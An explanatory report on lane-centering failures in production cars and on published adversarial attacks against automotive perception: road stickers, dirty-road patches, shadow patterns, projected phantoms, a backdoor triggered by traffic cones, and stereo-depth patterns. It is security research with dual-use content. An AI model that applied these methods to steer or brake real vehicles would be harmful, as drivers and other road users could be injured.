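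A car can detect lane lines well and still steer badly. A Hyundai Ioniq 5 detected the lines clearly but moved 0.4 meters to the left where another lane merged, and the system later switched off. On a different stretch of road, a Ford Mach-E stayed centered where the road split. Wang and colleagues suspect from the car's behavior that its software follows whichever line does not change.

On a sharp left curve, the Ioniq 5 drifted 1.2 meters to the right because its steering could not keep up. Carmakers limit the torque that lane centering can apply and how quickly the torque can rise, as a safety measure. Wang and colleagues derive how quickly it has to rise when a car enters a curve at constant speed:

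dT/dt = K × v³ × d(1/R)/dx

The rate at which the steering torque must change as a car enters a curve rises with the cube of its speed, so entering the same curve at 75 mph instead of 60 mph nearly doubles the required rate. The maximum torque matters too, because it limits the sideways acceleration the system can produce. If that limit is 3 m/s², a car entering a curve with a radius of 250 meters at 30 m/s falls short of the 3.6 m/s² it needs. The shortfall carries it 0.3 meters outward in one second and 1.2 meters in two, even if the software locates the lane exactly.

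Wang and colleagues also found that cars drift outward in proportion to curvature, whereas skilled human drivers move slightly toward the inside. But the average drift is small. If their formula uses the same unit for curvature as the rest of the paper, a curve with a radius of 167 meters adds only 5 centimeters. Steering limits and lost lane lines more likely explain the large departures.

The study does not give a failure rate per mile or per curve, and its data could not support a reliable one. Drivers in the Florida part of the collection used lane centering as much as they could, and the tests focused on difficult roads and weather. The researchers compared the failures with a similar amount of normal driving, so failures are heavily overrepresented. They also measured lane position with openpilot's vision model, so a failure may go unrecorded if that model and the car's own system misread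 the same faded line.

The amount of driving is also small for 62 models. At an average of 50 mph, 389 hours is about 19,500 miles, or roughly 310 miles per model. A model with no failures in 310 miles could still have a true rate of one per 100 miles. (With no failures in N miles, the 95% upper limit is about 3/N.)

### Mountain View, March 2018

The best-documented lane-centering crash happened on March 23, 2018, on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from the car's log.

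The Tesla was in the second lane from the left, and the leftmost lane was an exit to State Route 85. A gore, a triangle of pavement not meant for driving, separated the two lanes. It began as a single white line that split in two, and widened to 17.5 feet at a crash attenuator, a device that cushions impacts with the barrier. The line on the gore's right edge, which was also the left line of the Tesla's lane, was worn and faded along the first half of the gore, while the line on the left edge was much easier to see.

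In the table, the last column is a calculation that assumes the gore widened evenly. The rest is from the log.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Distance to attenuator | Vehicle ahead | Steering wheel | Width of gore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 64.2 | 199 m | 26 m | 1.6° left | – |
| 5.9 | 64.1 | 171 m | 25 m | 5.6° left | 0.6 m |
| 4.9 | 63.1 | 142 m | 25 m | 0.8° left | 1.4 m |
| 3.9 | 61.9 | 114 m | none | 0.3° right | 2.2 m |
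| 2.9 | 62.4 | 86 m | none | 1.1° right | 2.9 m |
| 1.9 | 65.3 | 58 m | none | 1.0° right | 3.7 m |
| 0.9 | 68.4 | 28 m | none | 3.8° left | 4.6 m |
| 0 | 70.8 | 0 m | – | – | 5.3 m |

The decisive steering movement came 5.9 seconds before impact, when the two edges of the gore were about 0.6 meters apart. The edges diverged at about 1.6 degrees, so a car that followed the left edge instead of the right would turn nearly as much as in the 2-degree example above. Tesla's engineers thought the system had probably lost its lane prediction briefly, identified a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. The NTSB could not establish the exact reason. Bright sun shone toward the camera from slightly to the left, but investigators who drove the route at the same time of day found only minor glare and could see the lines clearly.

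Two seconds after the steering movement, the Tesla was in the middle of the gore. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, the system detected a "right high-confidence lane line" about 3.5 seconds before impact and was tracking both edges of the gore. It had misidentified the gore as a lane. The gore looked more and more like one, since it had no markings inside and was as wide as a normal lane about two seconds before impact.

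The steering error also caused the car to speed up. The Tesla had been following a sedan, which stayed in the correct lane. Once the Tesla was in the gore, cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead and accelerated the car toward its set speed of 75 mph. The car hit the attenuator at 70.8 mph, with about 30% more kinetic energy than it would have had at 61.9 mph.

Autosteer did not alert the driver when it steered the car out of the lane, and collision warning and emergency braking did not respond to the attenuator because Tesla had designed them to detect vehicles. The driver did not brake or steer, most likely because he was distracted by a game on his phone.

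The NTSB's probable cause for the Mountain View crash lists first that Autopilot steered the car into the gore "due to system limitations", then the driver's distraction and overreliance on the automation. The agency's probable cause for the Williston crash had not included the system's failure to detect the truck. The difference is reasonable, because Autopilot created the danger at Mountain View, whereas at Williston it failed to prevent a collision after a truck driver had created the danger.

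Autosteer had made the same mistake before. Four days before the crash, the driver texted a friend that Autopilot had almost made him hit the median again. The NTSB examined 15 days of his morning commute data and found two similar movements, on February 27 and March 19. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and steered back within two seconds. According to GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?*, Autosteer turned the wheel 6 degrees toward the gore in the February incident, almost the same as in the fatal crash. Two failures in at most 15 commutes is a very high rate for one location, but it would not be visible in an average per mile across all roads.

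The layout probably misleads human drivers too. Drivers had damaged this attenuator at least 12 times since 2006, and it had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other left-exit attenuator in the district. A Toyota had crushed it 11 days before the Tesla crash, and the state had not yet replaced it. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working.

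After the crash, California repainted the lines and added chevrons inside the gore. Tesla told the NTSB that chevrons would not have changed what its software did that day, though they might help later versions. The NTSB accepted that the missing chevrons had probably not contributed, but this finding does not cover the worn line, which remains a plausible part of the cause.

Tesla changed its lane prediction and, in June 2018, added an immediate alert for drivers with their hands off the wheel. The alert appears if the system detects unusual lane lines, or if it finds no valid lane and there is no vehicle ahead. The NTSB said it was unknown whether the changes would have prevented the crash. The no-lane condition would not have applied when the Tesla began to steer left, because it was still following the sedan. The unusual-lines condition would have applied only if the software had classified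 the lines as unusual, and it seems to have treated the gore as an ordinary lane.

### Wrong lanes under Full Self-Driving

City driving adds another kind of error, in which the car may follow a lane accurately but is in the wrong one. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, of traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Many of them involved red lights, but two groups concern lanes:

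| What the car reportedly did | Crash reports filed by Tesla | Complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed a double yellow line, or tried to turn onto a road in the wrong direction | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn-only lane, or turned from a lane meant for going straight | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Some complaints describe several violations, so the numbers overlap and can't be added up. Most are also drivers' own accounts.

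To avoid these errors, the software has to recognize what the markings mean as well as where they are. In the United States, yellow lines separate opposing traffic and white lines separate lanes going the same way, so a car that detects a yellow line but misses or ignores its color can end up facing oncoming traffic. NHTSA has not said whether the Teslas failed to detect the markings or detected them and chose the wrong path. Better cameras would help only if the cars failed to detect the markings.

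NHTSA is focusing on whether drivers had a realistic chance to intervene. Some of the cars reportedly changed into an opposing lane with little warning. If two cars approach each other, each at 45 mph, a 100-meter gap closes in about 2.5 seconds. In that time, the driver has to notice the mistake, take over and steer back.

In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for data on how the system detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). Tesla asked for more time, partly because it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, according to an extension notice from NHTSA (2026). Another NHTSA notice (2026) moved the deadline for one answer to April 13. The two sides had held a series of meetings by then, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). On September 2, 2026, Sina's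 *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) put the number of reports at about 80 and said the case was still in preliminary evaluation, the first stage, with no recall.

### The New Jersey median crossing

The cause of a fatal crash in New Jersey is not public, but it looks like a lane-centering failure. At about 8:31 a.m. on August 22, 2026, a 2021 Tesla Model Y ran off the left side of Route 55 in Vineland, crossed the grass median and hit a tree. It then slid into oncoming traffic and struck a Chevrolet SUV, killing the SUV's driver. The police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla's report to NHTSA lists the driver assistance system as "Verified Engaged", with other information redacted.

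This does not show that the system steered the car off the road. NHTSA requires carmakers to report a fatal crash if a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the impact, and a car at 65 mph travels almost 900 meters in that time. The driver could have taken over and lost control, for example, or a mechanical fault or medical emergency could have caused the crash. The car's steering log would probably settle the question, as it did in Mountain View.

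## How marks on the road can steer a car

In Mountain View, worn paint and a confusing road layout probably led a car out of its lane. Someone who can test how a lane detector responds to different marks can cause the same kind of error on purpose. Since 2019, researchers have done this with stickers, printed patches and patterns of sunlight, mostly in simulation and sometimes with real cars.

### Adversarial examples

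An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a neural network give a badly wrong output. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, a 2019 report by the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, illustrates this with a well-known picture of a panda. An image-recognition network labeled the picture correctly with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added noise too faint for people to see, the network labeled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

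The noise can be this faint because the attacker chooses how to change each pixel. For small changes, the effect on a network's score is approximately:

change in score ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + ... + gₙδₙ

Here δ₁ is the change in the brightness of the first pixel, and g₁ is how much the score rises when that pixel gets one level brighter. Suppose an image has 1.2 million pixels, and changing any one of them by one level moves the score up or down by 0.00001. If every pixel changes by one level in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.01. If the attacker instead brightens every pixel with a positive g and darkens every pixel with a negative one, the score rises by 12, which is more than the gap of 3 between the raw scores for truck and background in the earlier example.

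Real networks are more complex than this, so attackers make a small change, recalculate the g values and repeat. Researchers call this a white-box attack because it requires access to the network's internals. In a black-box attack, attackers see only the network's output, so they have to try many changes and keep the ones that work best.

A physical adversarial attack changes part of the surroundings, because nobody on a road can adjust every pixel in a camera image. The change has to work from different distances and angles, in different light and after printing, so it is usually large enough to see, and the attacker tries to make it look harmless. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* describes how the computer scientist Dawn Song used innocuous-looking stickers to make a stop sign register as a 45 mph speed limit.

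### Why lanes are harder to attack than signs

Misreading a lane for a moment has almost no effect on a car's path, whereas misreading a stop sign at the wrong moment may send the car straight through an intersection. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) calculated the effect of a brief lane error on cars running openpilot, which limits how quickly the steering can turn. Even if the network's output is completely wrong in one frame, the steering angle can change by only 1.25 degrees before the next frame. At 45 mph, this moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimeters.

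To push a car out of its lane, an attack has to cause errors in the same direction in many consecutive frames. This is difficult because once the car starts to turn, the camera sees the road from a different position and angle, and a mark designed for the original view may stop working or even steer the car back. Many lane detectors also use information from earlier frames to keep their output stable.

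The driver may take over if the road looks strange or the car starts to drift. Sato and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if the car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds, a commonly used average for how long drivers take to react to a road hazard. The car had to move 0.735 meters sideways on a highway and 0.285 meters on narrower local roads.

### Stickers and a Tesla Model S

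Tencent Keen Security Lab tested a Tesla Model S running software version 2018.6.1. The researchers had broken into the car's Autopilot computer, so they could feed it altered camera images and see which lane lines it detected.

The researchers first tried to make the system overlook a real lane line. Strong noise or patches around the line in the image made the line disappear from the output, but weaker noise barely affected detection. Patches on a real road also removed the left line from the car's display, but the researchers thought a driver would easily notice the patches. They concluded that it would be hard to disable lane recognition in a moving Tesla with unobtrusive marks, and suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lines.

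Creating a false line was much easier. Three small squares added to a camera image were enough for the network to detect a lane line with high confidence. The researchers then put small stickers on the road at an intersection and drove through it with Autosteer on. The car followed the false line into the lane for oncoming traffic.

These results may have the same cause. A network that learns to fill in missing parts of worn lines needs little evidence to detect a line, so it readily detects both false lines and real lines that someone has tried to hide.

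According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla replied that the test was "not a real-world concern given that a driver can easily override Autopilot". In that reply, Tesla did not dispute what the car did, but relied entirely on the driver to notice the error and steer back in time. Tesla could also have pointed out that its manual excluded roads with cross traffic.

Some of the same researchers worked with academic colleagues on *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2021), which replaced trial and error on the road with an automatic search. They used a Model S 75 with the same software version and treated its lane detector as a black box. For each candidate mark, they measured how visible the mark was in the camera image and how clearly the false line appeared in the detector's output. A search algorithm then looked for marks that were hard for people to see but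 produced a strong false line.

The search worked in all five scenes tested, including an underground garage. Real stickers based on the results also produced false lines, in bright light and in the dark. In the driving test, the car crossed an intersection at an average of more than 40 km/h with no human input. It moved 5.1 meters sideways and kept driving in the oncoming lane.

Jing and colleagues use the term "over-sensitivity" for the software's tendency to mistake stickers on the road for lane markings. With a higher detection threshold, the software would ignore more stickers, but it would also miss more worn lane markings, which are far more common than stickers.

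In both studies, the road had no real lane line on the side where the false one was placed. The road test by Jing and colleagues is also a demonstration, with no success rate over repeated drives. It shows that a few marks could send this car into oncoming traffic, but not how often they would, or whether they would work on a road with clear lane lines.

### The dirty road patch

Sato and colleagues studied roads with lane lines, where lane centering is supposed to work. They designed a patch that looks like a dirty road repair. The patch made openpilot steer out of the lane even though the real lane lines were still visible.

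The study assumed an attacker who has the same system as the victim, knows exactly how it works and how the car responds to steering, and has recorded camera images of the road. It also assumed that the victim drives at the speed limit with no vehicle close ahead. These assumptions are realistic for openpilot because its code is public. For a closed system, the attacker would first have to reverse engineer the software.

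A computer then searches for the pattern that bends the car's planned path most strongly to one side. In general form, it maximizes:

B(x₁) + B(x₂) + ... + B(x_T) − λ × V(δ)

Here δ is the pattern on the patch, and x₁ to x_T are the successive camera images. B measures how strongly the planned path bends toward the chosen side in each image. V measures how much the pattern stands out from the road surface, and λ sets how much V counts relative to B.

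Each image in this sum depends on how the patch has already changed the car's path. If the patch makes the car steer left in the first image, the second has to show the road from farther left. Running a test drive for each of the thousands of steps in the search would be impractical, so Sato and colleagues calculated the car's movement with a simple motion model and shifted and rotated the recorded images to match.

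The researchers also restricted the pattern so it would look ordinary. It could use only grays darker than the lane lines. The original lines had to remain unchanged wherever the patch covered them, and part of the patch had to stay plain.

Sato and colleagues attacked openpilot 0.7.0, released in December 2019. They took 40 short clips from real drives in California, half on highways and half on local roads, and tried to steer the car both left and right in each one. They added the patches digitally and used the motion model to calculate where the car would go.

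With the least conspicuous patterns, the attack succeeded in 97.5% of the 80 cases and took 0.903 seconds on average. With more visible patterns, it succeeded in all 80 and took about 0.89 seconds.

Sato and colleagues' patch was much more effective because its design accounted for the car's movement. They compared it with a patch optimized for a single frame and with solid white lines drawn over the same area. On the largest area compared, their patch succeeded every time, while the single-frame patch succeeded 50% of the time and the drawn lines 54%. On the smallest area, the rates were 66%, 0% and 2.5%, respectively. The 2.5% rate for drawn lines suggests that the small stickers from the Tesla experiments would have had little effect on openpilot where real lane lines were visible, but it is not direct evidence about Tesla's software.

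To move 0.735 meters sideways in 0.9 seconds, a car needs a sideways acceleration of about 1.8 m/s², which a driver would feel. But a driver who took 2.5 seconds to react would be far too late to keep the car from reaching the lane line. An attentive driver may react sooner, since the Mountain View driver, with his hands on the wheel, had corrected similar errors within two seconds. Even so, a car that kept accelerating sideways at that rate for two seconds would move 3.6 meters, a full lane width. Whether a crash follows depends on what is in the next lane and on how long the patch stays in view.

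Drivers could also take over before reaching the patch. Sato and colleagues showed 100 people the road from the driver's seat and asked whether they would do so. Even for the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% said they would have taken over before the attack took effect. For the two less visible patterns, fewer than 15% said so at 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, no more than for a clean repair patch. People may be more or less cautious in a survey than in a moving car, so these figures are only a rough guide.

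### From the computer to a real car

For safety and legal reasons, Sato and colleagues tested separate parts of the process instead of putting a patch on a public road and driving over it.

To test whether a printed patch would still work, researchers built a paper road at 1:12 scale and pointed openpilot's own camera device at it. They had designed the patch to produce a steering angle of 23.4 degrees to the left, and the software requested 24.5 degrees. Without the patch, it requested 0.9 degrees to the right. With the patch, the requested angle stayed between 20 and 24 degrees to the left under 12 lighting conditions, from sunset to an overcast midday. This is good evidence that the effect survives printing and photography. However, the camera stood still, so the test did not include motion blur or the changing view from a moving car.

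Tests in a driving simulator checked whether the patch could steer a moving car into a concrete barrier in one scenario and an oncoming truck in the other. The car started from 18 positions in each scenario, with ten runs per position, and it crashed in all 360 runs. These tests used openpilot 0.6.6 and a much larger patch than the tests with recorded drives, so the 100% crash rate overstates what a smaller patch would do.

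Finally, the team tested openpilot in a real 2019 Toyota Camry at about 28 mph. They fed the false lane data from the simulation directly into the software rather than putting a patch on the road, and placed cardboard boxes beside the lane as obstacles. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the false data and in none of the ten without it.

The Camry's other safety functions did not help. Lane departure warning gave no alert because it used the same false lane lines. Forward collision warning went off in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 6 meters away. Automatic emergency braking never activated, but this is hard to interpret because cardboard reflects radar weakly and the system is designed for vehicles. The missing lane warning is more informative, because a backup that relies on the same lane detector will usually fail along with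 it.

These tests make it plausible that a printed patch could have steered a car running this version of openpilot off the road, but they do not measure how often real patches would succeed on real roads. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) notes that only some adversarial patches both fool the network and lead to unsafe driving. Its own tests, like the Camry test, insert the false output directly, so they do not test whether a patch would fool the network.

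### Accurate lane detectors can be easy to attack

The results for openpilot raise the question of whether a better lane detector would have resisted. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, compared four research models that find lines in different ways:

- SCNN decides for each pixel whether it belongs to a lane line.
- UltraFast looks for the most likely position of each line in every row of the image.
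- PolyLaneNet directly outputs the coefficients of a curve, an approach similar to that of openpilot at the time.
- LaneATT starts from a set of straight lines and adjusts them to fit the image.

Researchers usually rank lane detection models by accuracy, the share of points on a lane line that the model places within 20 pixels of the correct position. Sato and Chen measured accuracy, then connected each model to openpilot's steering software and simulated 40 attacks based on real highway drives. An attack succeeded if it moved the car at least 0.735 meters toward the chosen side within 2.5 seconds.

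| Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with drawn lines | Left its path without attack | Success of white-box patch | Success of drawn lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 78% | 20% | 78% | 90% |
| SCNN | 89% | 72% | 30% | 78% | 58% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 58% | 25% | 75% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 68% | 5% | 48% | 30% |

LaneATT had the highest accuracy, both without an attack and with lines drawn on the road, but those lines steered it off course in 36 of 40 cases. PolyLaneNet had the lowest accuracy without an attack and was the hardest to steer off course.

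Accuracy, the share of lane points a model places correctly, is a poor guide to how the car will steer. If a model places a lane line 25 pixels to the side of the real one but parallel to it, all its points count as wrong, yet the car still drives straight. A slight bend in the detected line near the car can steer the car out of its lane even when most of the points count as correct. Accuracy also gives distant points the same weight as nearby ones, although nearby points matter more for steering.

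This does not make PolyLaneNet the safest choice. Sato and Chen point out that it tends to predict straight lines, which helps on mostly straight highways. A model that always predicted a straight road would be immune to every patch but could not follow a curve. All four models were also trained on brighter images than those in the driving test, which may explain why three of them left their path in 20 to 30% of drives without any attack. The ranking could therefore change on other roads or after retraining, but the mismatch between accuracy and safe steering would remain.

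In the same comparison, the dirty patch's success rate fell to between 25% and 53% when Sato and Chen designed it without access to the model's internals. Drawn lines, also designed without that access, succeeded more often against all four models. A patch made for one model often worked on another, though usually less well.

### Newer lane detectors and patterns of light

The software in these experiments is now outdated. Tesla has replaced its 2018 version many times, and openpilot no longer steers by detected lane lines. The weaknesses have not disappeared, because newer models still learn from images which patterns indicate a lane.

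*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) shows this for three more recent lane detectors, CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet. The attack uses sunlight instead of paint or stickers. Lane detection software often reduces shadows in the image so that they don't hide lane lines. A bright strip inside a shadow can remain after this step and look much like paint.

In simulations with openpilot, the false lines caused dangerous driving in up to 100% of runs. When the researchers tested the attack on a real car with a comma 3X, a recent openpilot device, the car left its lane and hit a barrier. This test combined a physical pattern, a camera and a moving car, which Sato and colleagues had been unable to do. In a separate study under simulated driving conditions, 83.6% of participants did not notice the pattern.

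Shadow attacks are unreliable, however, because they depend heavily on the time of day and the weather, as *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes. The paper focuses on a different target, software that maps the lanes around the car as it drives.

Shadows also cause errors without an attacker. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) created 94 simulated scenes with 14 kinds of misleading patterns, such as shadows, reflections and tire marks. These reduced lane detectors' accuracy by an average of 5.27%, and shadows, the most harmful kind, reduced it by up to 7.20%. In Sato and Chen's tests, the white-box patch cut LaneATT's accuracy from 94% to 51%. The studies used different images and models, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much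 more harmful a deliberately designed pattern is than an accidental one. But drivers encounter accidental patterns every day, and in some of the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, these made openpilot crash.

In a backdoor attack, an attacker with access to the training data adds manipulated examples so that the finished model works normally until a certain object triggers an error. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) used traffic cones as the trigger for a manipulated LaneATT model. In 100 photos from four closed roads, the attack worked 57% of the time. The test covered single images, not driving, and a carmaker's training data is much harder to reach than a road surface.

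### Attacks on end-to-end models

An end-to-end model outputs a path rather than detected lane lines, which makes the attacker's job easier in one respect. Sato and colleagues had to target the lane lines because the steps between those lines and the steering command prevented them from calculating how each pixel affected the steering. An attacker with a copy of an end-to-end model can often calculate each pixel's effect on the path directly.

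Modified versions of openpilot may also share weaknesses with the original. Gao and colleagues kept its image-processing part unchanged and retrained only the layers that choose the path, which altered the model's weights by 3.9%. A pattern that misleads the image-processing part could therefore affect both versions, though nobody has shown this for their model.

Some newer research models score each path in a fixed list and follow the one with the highest score. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) found in *Off the Rails* that the best scores are often close together. If a safe path scores 2.1 and a dangerous one 2.0, a small change in the image can reverse their order and make the car's plan jump to the dangerous path. The models they tested had no separate safety check after this choice.

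When Bouzidi and colleagues attacked four such models with faint changes to the front camera image, the rate of at-fault collisions rose to between 25.8% and 50.7%. These figures apply to an attacker who can alter the camera feed inside the car, which requires much more access than putting something on the road. The team also designed patches that could be attached to other vehicles, but tested them only by adding them to recorded images.

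How long an attack has to last also depends on its goal, since making a car drive badly is easier than making it follow a particular path. *AD²* (2026) examined attacks that use sound or electromagnetic signals to disturb the camera. In simulation, disturbing only some of the frames made end-to-end models drive significantly worse. This is consistent with the calculation that a single bad frame moves a car by less than a millimeter, because the disturbance kept returning.

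In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attempted the harder task of leading a car to a destination the attacker chooses. Their attack uses a screen on the back of a vehicle driving ahead of the victim's car. A rear-facing camera films the car, and the image on the screen changes when the car turns too little or too much. Sato and colleagues used a fixed pattern, so they had to predict how the car would move and design the pattern accordingly.

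In simulation, the method redirected the targeted car on 34 of 39 routes while the car continued to obey traffic rules. The researchers also tested it on a small model car. They are mainly concerned about driverless taxis, whose passengers may not know the way. In a supervised car, the driver would probably notice a missed turn. But a driver watching only for dangerous maneuvers would have no obvious reason to intervene before then, because the car would appear to be driving normally.

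## Whether attacks work on cars people buy, and what defences achieve

Some of the attacks in the previous section only made a neural network misread an image. Others also got through tracking, planning and control, and made a simulated car leave its lane. Only a few made a real car do something dangerous.

An attack's success at one level of testing is weak evidence that it will succeed at the next, and most research has stayed at the lowest level, testing single components. *SoK* (2022), a survey of 63 works on AI security in autonomous driving, found that 90.5% tested a single component, such as an object detector, and 25.4% tested the effect on the car's driving, with some doing both. According to *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), earlier studies of patterns that hide objects from driving software all measured success frame by frame and did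 not check how the car would respond.

### What an attack loses on the way to the road

An attacker without access to a carmaker's neural network has to design the pattern on a substitute, usually a public research model, and hope it also works on the carmaker's network. The dirty road patch was much less effective when its designers had no access to the model's internals.

Even if an attack pattern fools the neural network, the rest of the software may not act on the error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) points out that attacks can make a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time without changing how the complete system drives. If the tracking software has followed a vehicle for several seconds, it can keep track of it when the detector misses it for a few frames. It can also filter out an object that appears only briefly.

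Light, distance and viewing angle also change as the car approaches. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a 1:18 scale model car wrapped in patterned film under varying conditions. The film fooled three families of vision models in 66% to 73% of cases, about 10% less than in the simulator. That drop is small, but the test involved only the vision models and a toy-sized car.

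Map data may conflict with a fake speed limit, and radar data may conflict with a fake obstacle. How much this helps depends on how the software handles the conflict. An attentive driver can also override the system.

### Hidden signs on four production cars

The most systematic test of production cars concerns traffic signs. Many newer cars read signs with the front camera and show them on the dashboard, and some also act on them. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They do not reveal which models they tested but list five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

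The researchers recreated three published methods for hiding a sign with stickers. With each method, they designed stickers against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. One of the cars could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits and one could read both. This made five pairs of car and sign, and 30 combinations of pair, method and detector. For each combination, they drove toward the sign three times at 5 mph, on the empty roof of a parking structure in afternoon sun. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

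Only two of the 30 combinations worked. Both hid the stop sign from the same car and worked in all three runs. The other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models.

Three runs per combination are very few, since an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three runs 6% of the time. But the attacks failed in all 84 runs, so it is unlikely that many of the 28 combinations would work that often. The low speed is a bigger limitation, because it probably made hiding a sign harder than in normal traffic. A car at 5 mph takes 22 seconds to cover 50 meters and has many chances to detect the sign, while a car at 35 mph takes 3.2 seconds.

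The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because they counted all sales of the five candidate brands but had tested only one model from each of four.

The two successes are still worrying for owners of that one car, because someone with no access to its software could reliably hide a stop sign from it, even though one of the two methods had worked on unfamiliar models only 18.9% of the time in its original paper.

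### Why fake signs are easier than hidden ones

Wang and colleagues think memory explains many of the failures. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as there. Ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for no more than three seconds after last detecting it.

If a car remembers a sign after detecting it once, an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attacker who wants to fake a sign has to succeed only once. With n independent moments and a success rate of p at each:

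hiding succeeds with probability pⁿ

faking succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 50% and n = 10, hiding works 0.1% of the time and faking works 99.9% of the time. Real moments are not independent, so the gap is smaller, but it can still be very large. When the researchers recalculated earlier results with memory included, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% or so to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker with full access to the model.

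Their road tests covered only hidden signs. The low success rate therefore gives no reassurance about fake ones.

### Projected people and half-second stop signs

Researchers had already fooled commercial systems with fake signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The same year, *MobilBye* described how a projector on a drone could show false signs to a Mobileye device, a camera unit that warns drivers.

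In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested a Tesla Model X with a phantom, their term for a flat image that a car takes for a real object. On a closed road, they projected a picture of a person onto the asphalt and drove toward it with cruise control set to 18 mph. The Tesla detected a pedestrian and braked to 14 mph.

In another test, a 42-inch television by the road stood in for a digital billboard. It played a McDonald's advertisement in which a stop sign appeared in one corner for half a second, and the Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road. A phantom had to last about 0.42 seconds to fool the Tesla reliably, while 0.125 seconds was enough for the Mobileye device, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how hacked billboards could force Tesla's autopilot into a collision*.

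The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but neither gets an echo from a projected person. Nassi and colleagues think Tesla followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the car reacted even if only the camera detected something. If so, the Model X differed from the Williston Tesla, whose emergency braking required the camera and radar to agree. Under such a policy, an attacker can make the car brake by fooling only the camera.

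Tesla has since replaced the software and the sensors, so these figures do not describe its current cars. The general weakness also appears without an attacker. *bAdvertisement* (2022), which tested a Mobileye device with signs hidden in printed advertisements, mentions a Tesla that slowed to a stop because it mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks go after distance estimates as well as signs and lanes. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing the views from two lenses:

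Z = fB/d

A stereo camera system calculates distance as fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses, and d is how far the object shifts between the two images. The software has to find the same point in both images, but a repeating pattern has several equally good matches. Suppose f is 1,500 pixels, B is 0.3 meters and a car is 30 meters ahead, which gives a shift of 15 pixels. If stripes on the car are 5 pixels apart and the software matches each stripe to its neighbor, it measures 20 pixels and places the car at 22.5 meters.

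The Florida team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it appear close enough to trigger automatic braking when it was actually farther away. A fence can accidentally have the same effect. The team used a real vehicle at a controlled test site, and found the same weakness in multiple sensors, algorithms and AI models.

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack that could get past tracking. A fixed pattern on the attacker's car causes a position error that changes with the viewing angle. The victim's car, driving behind, wrongly detects the attacker's car moving into its lane and brakes. Tracking filters out errors that jump from frame to frame, but this error changes smoothly, like real motion.

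*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) shows that scratching one lens of a commercial stereo camera can distort the camera's distance estimates even if the other lens is clean. However, the attacker needs to reach the camera. The glowing road markers in *Beyond the Glow* made lane detection models fail about 33% of the time in the best case and completely in the worst. Tests with a device running openpilot confirmed the risk.

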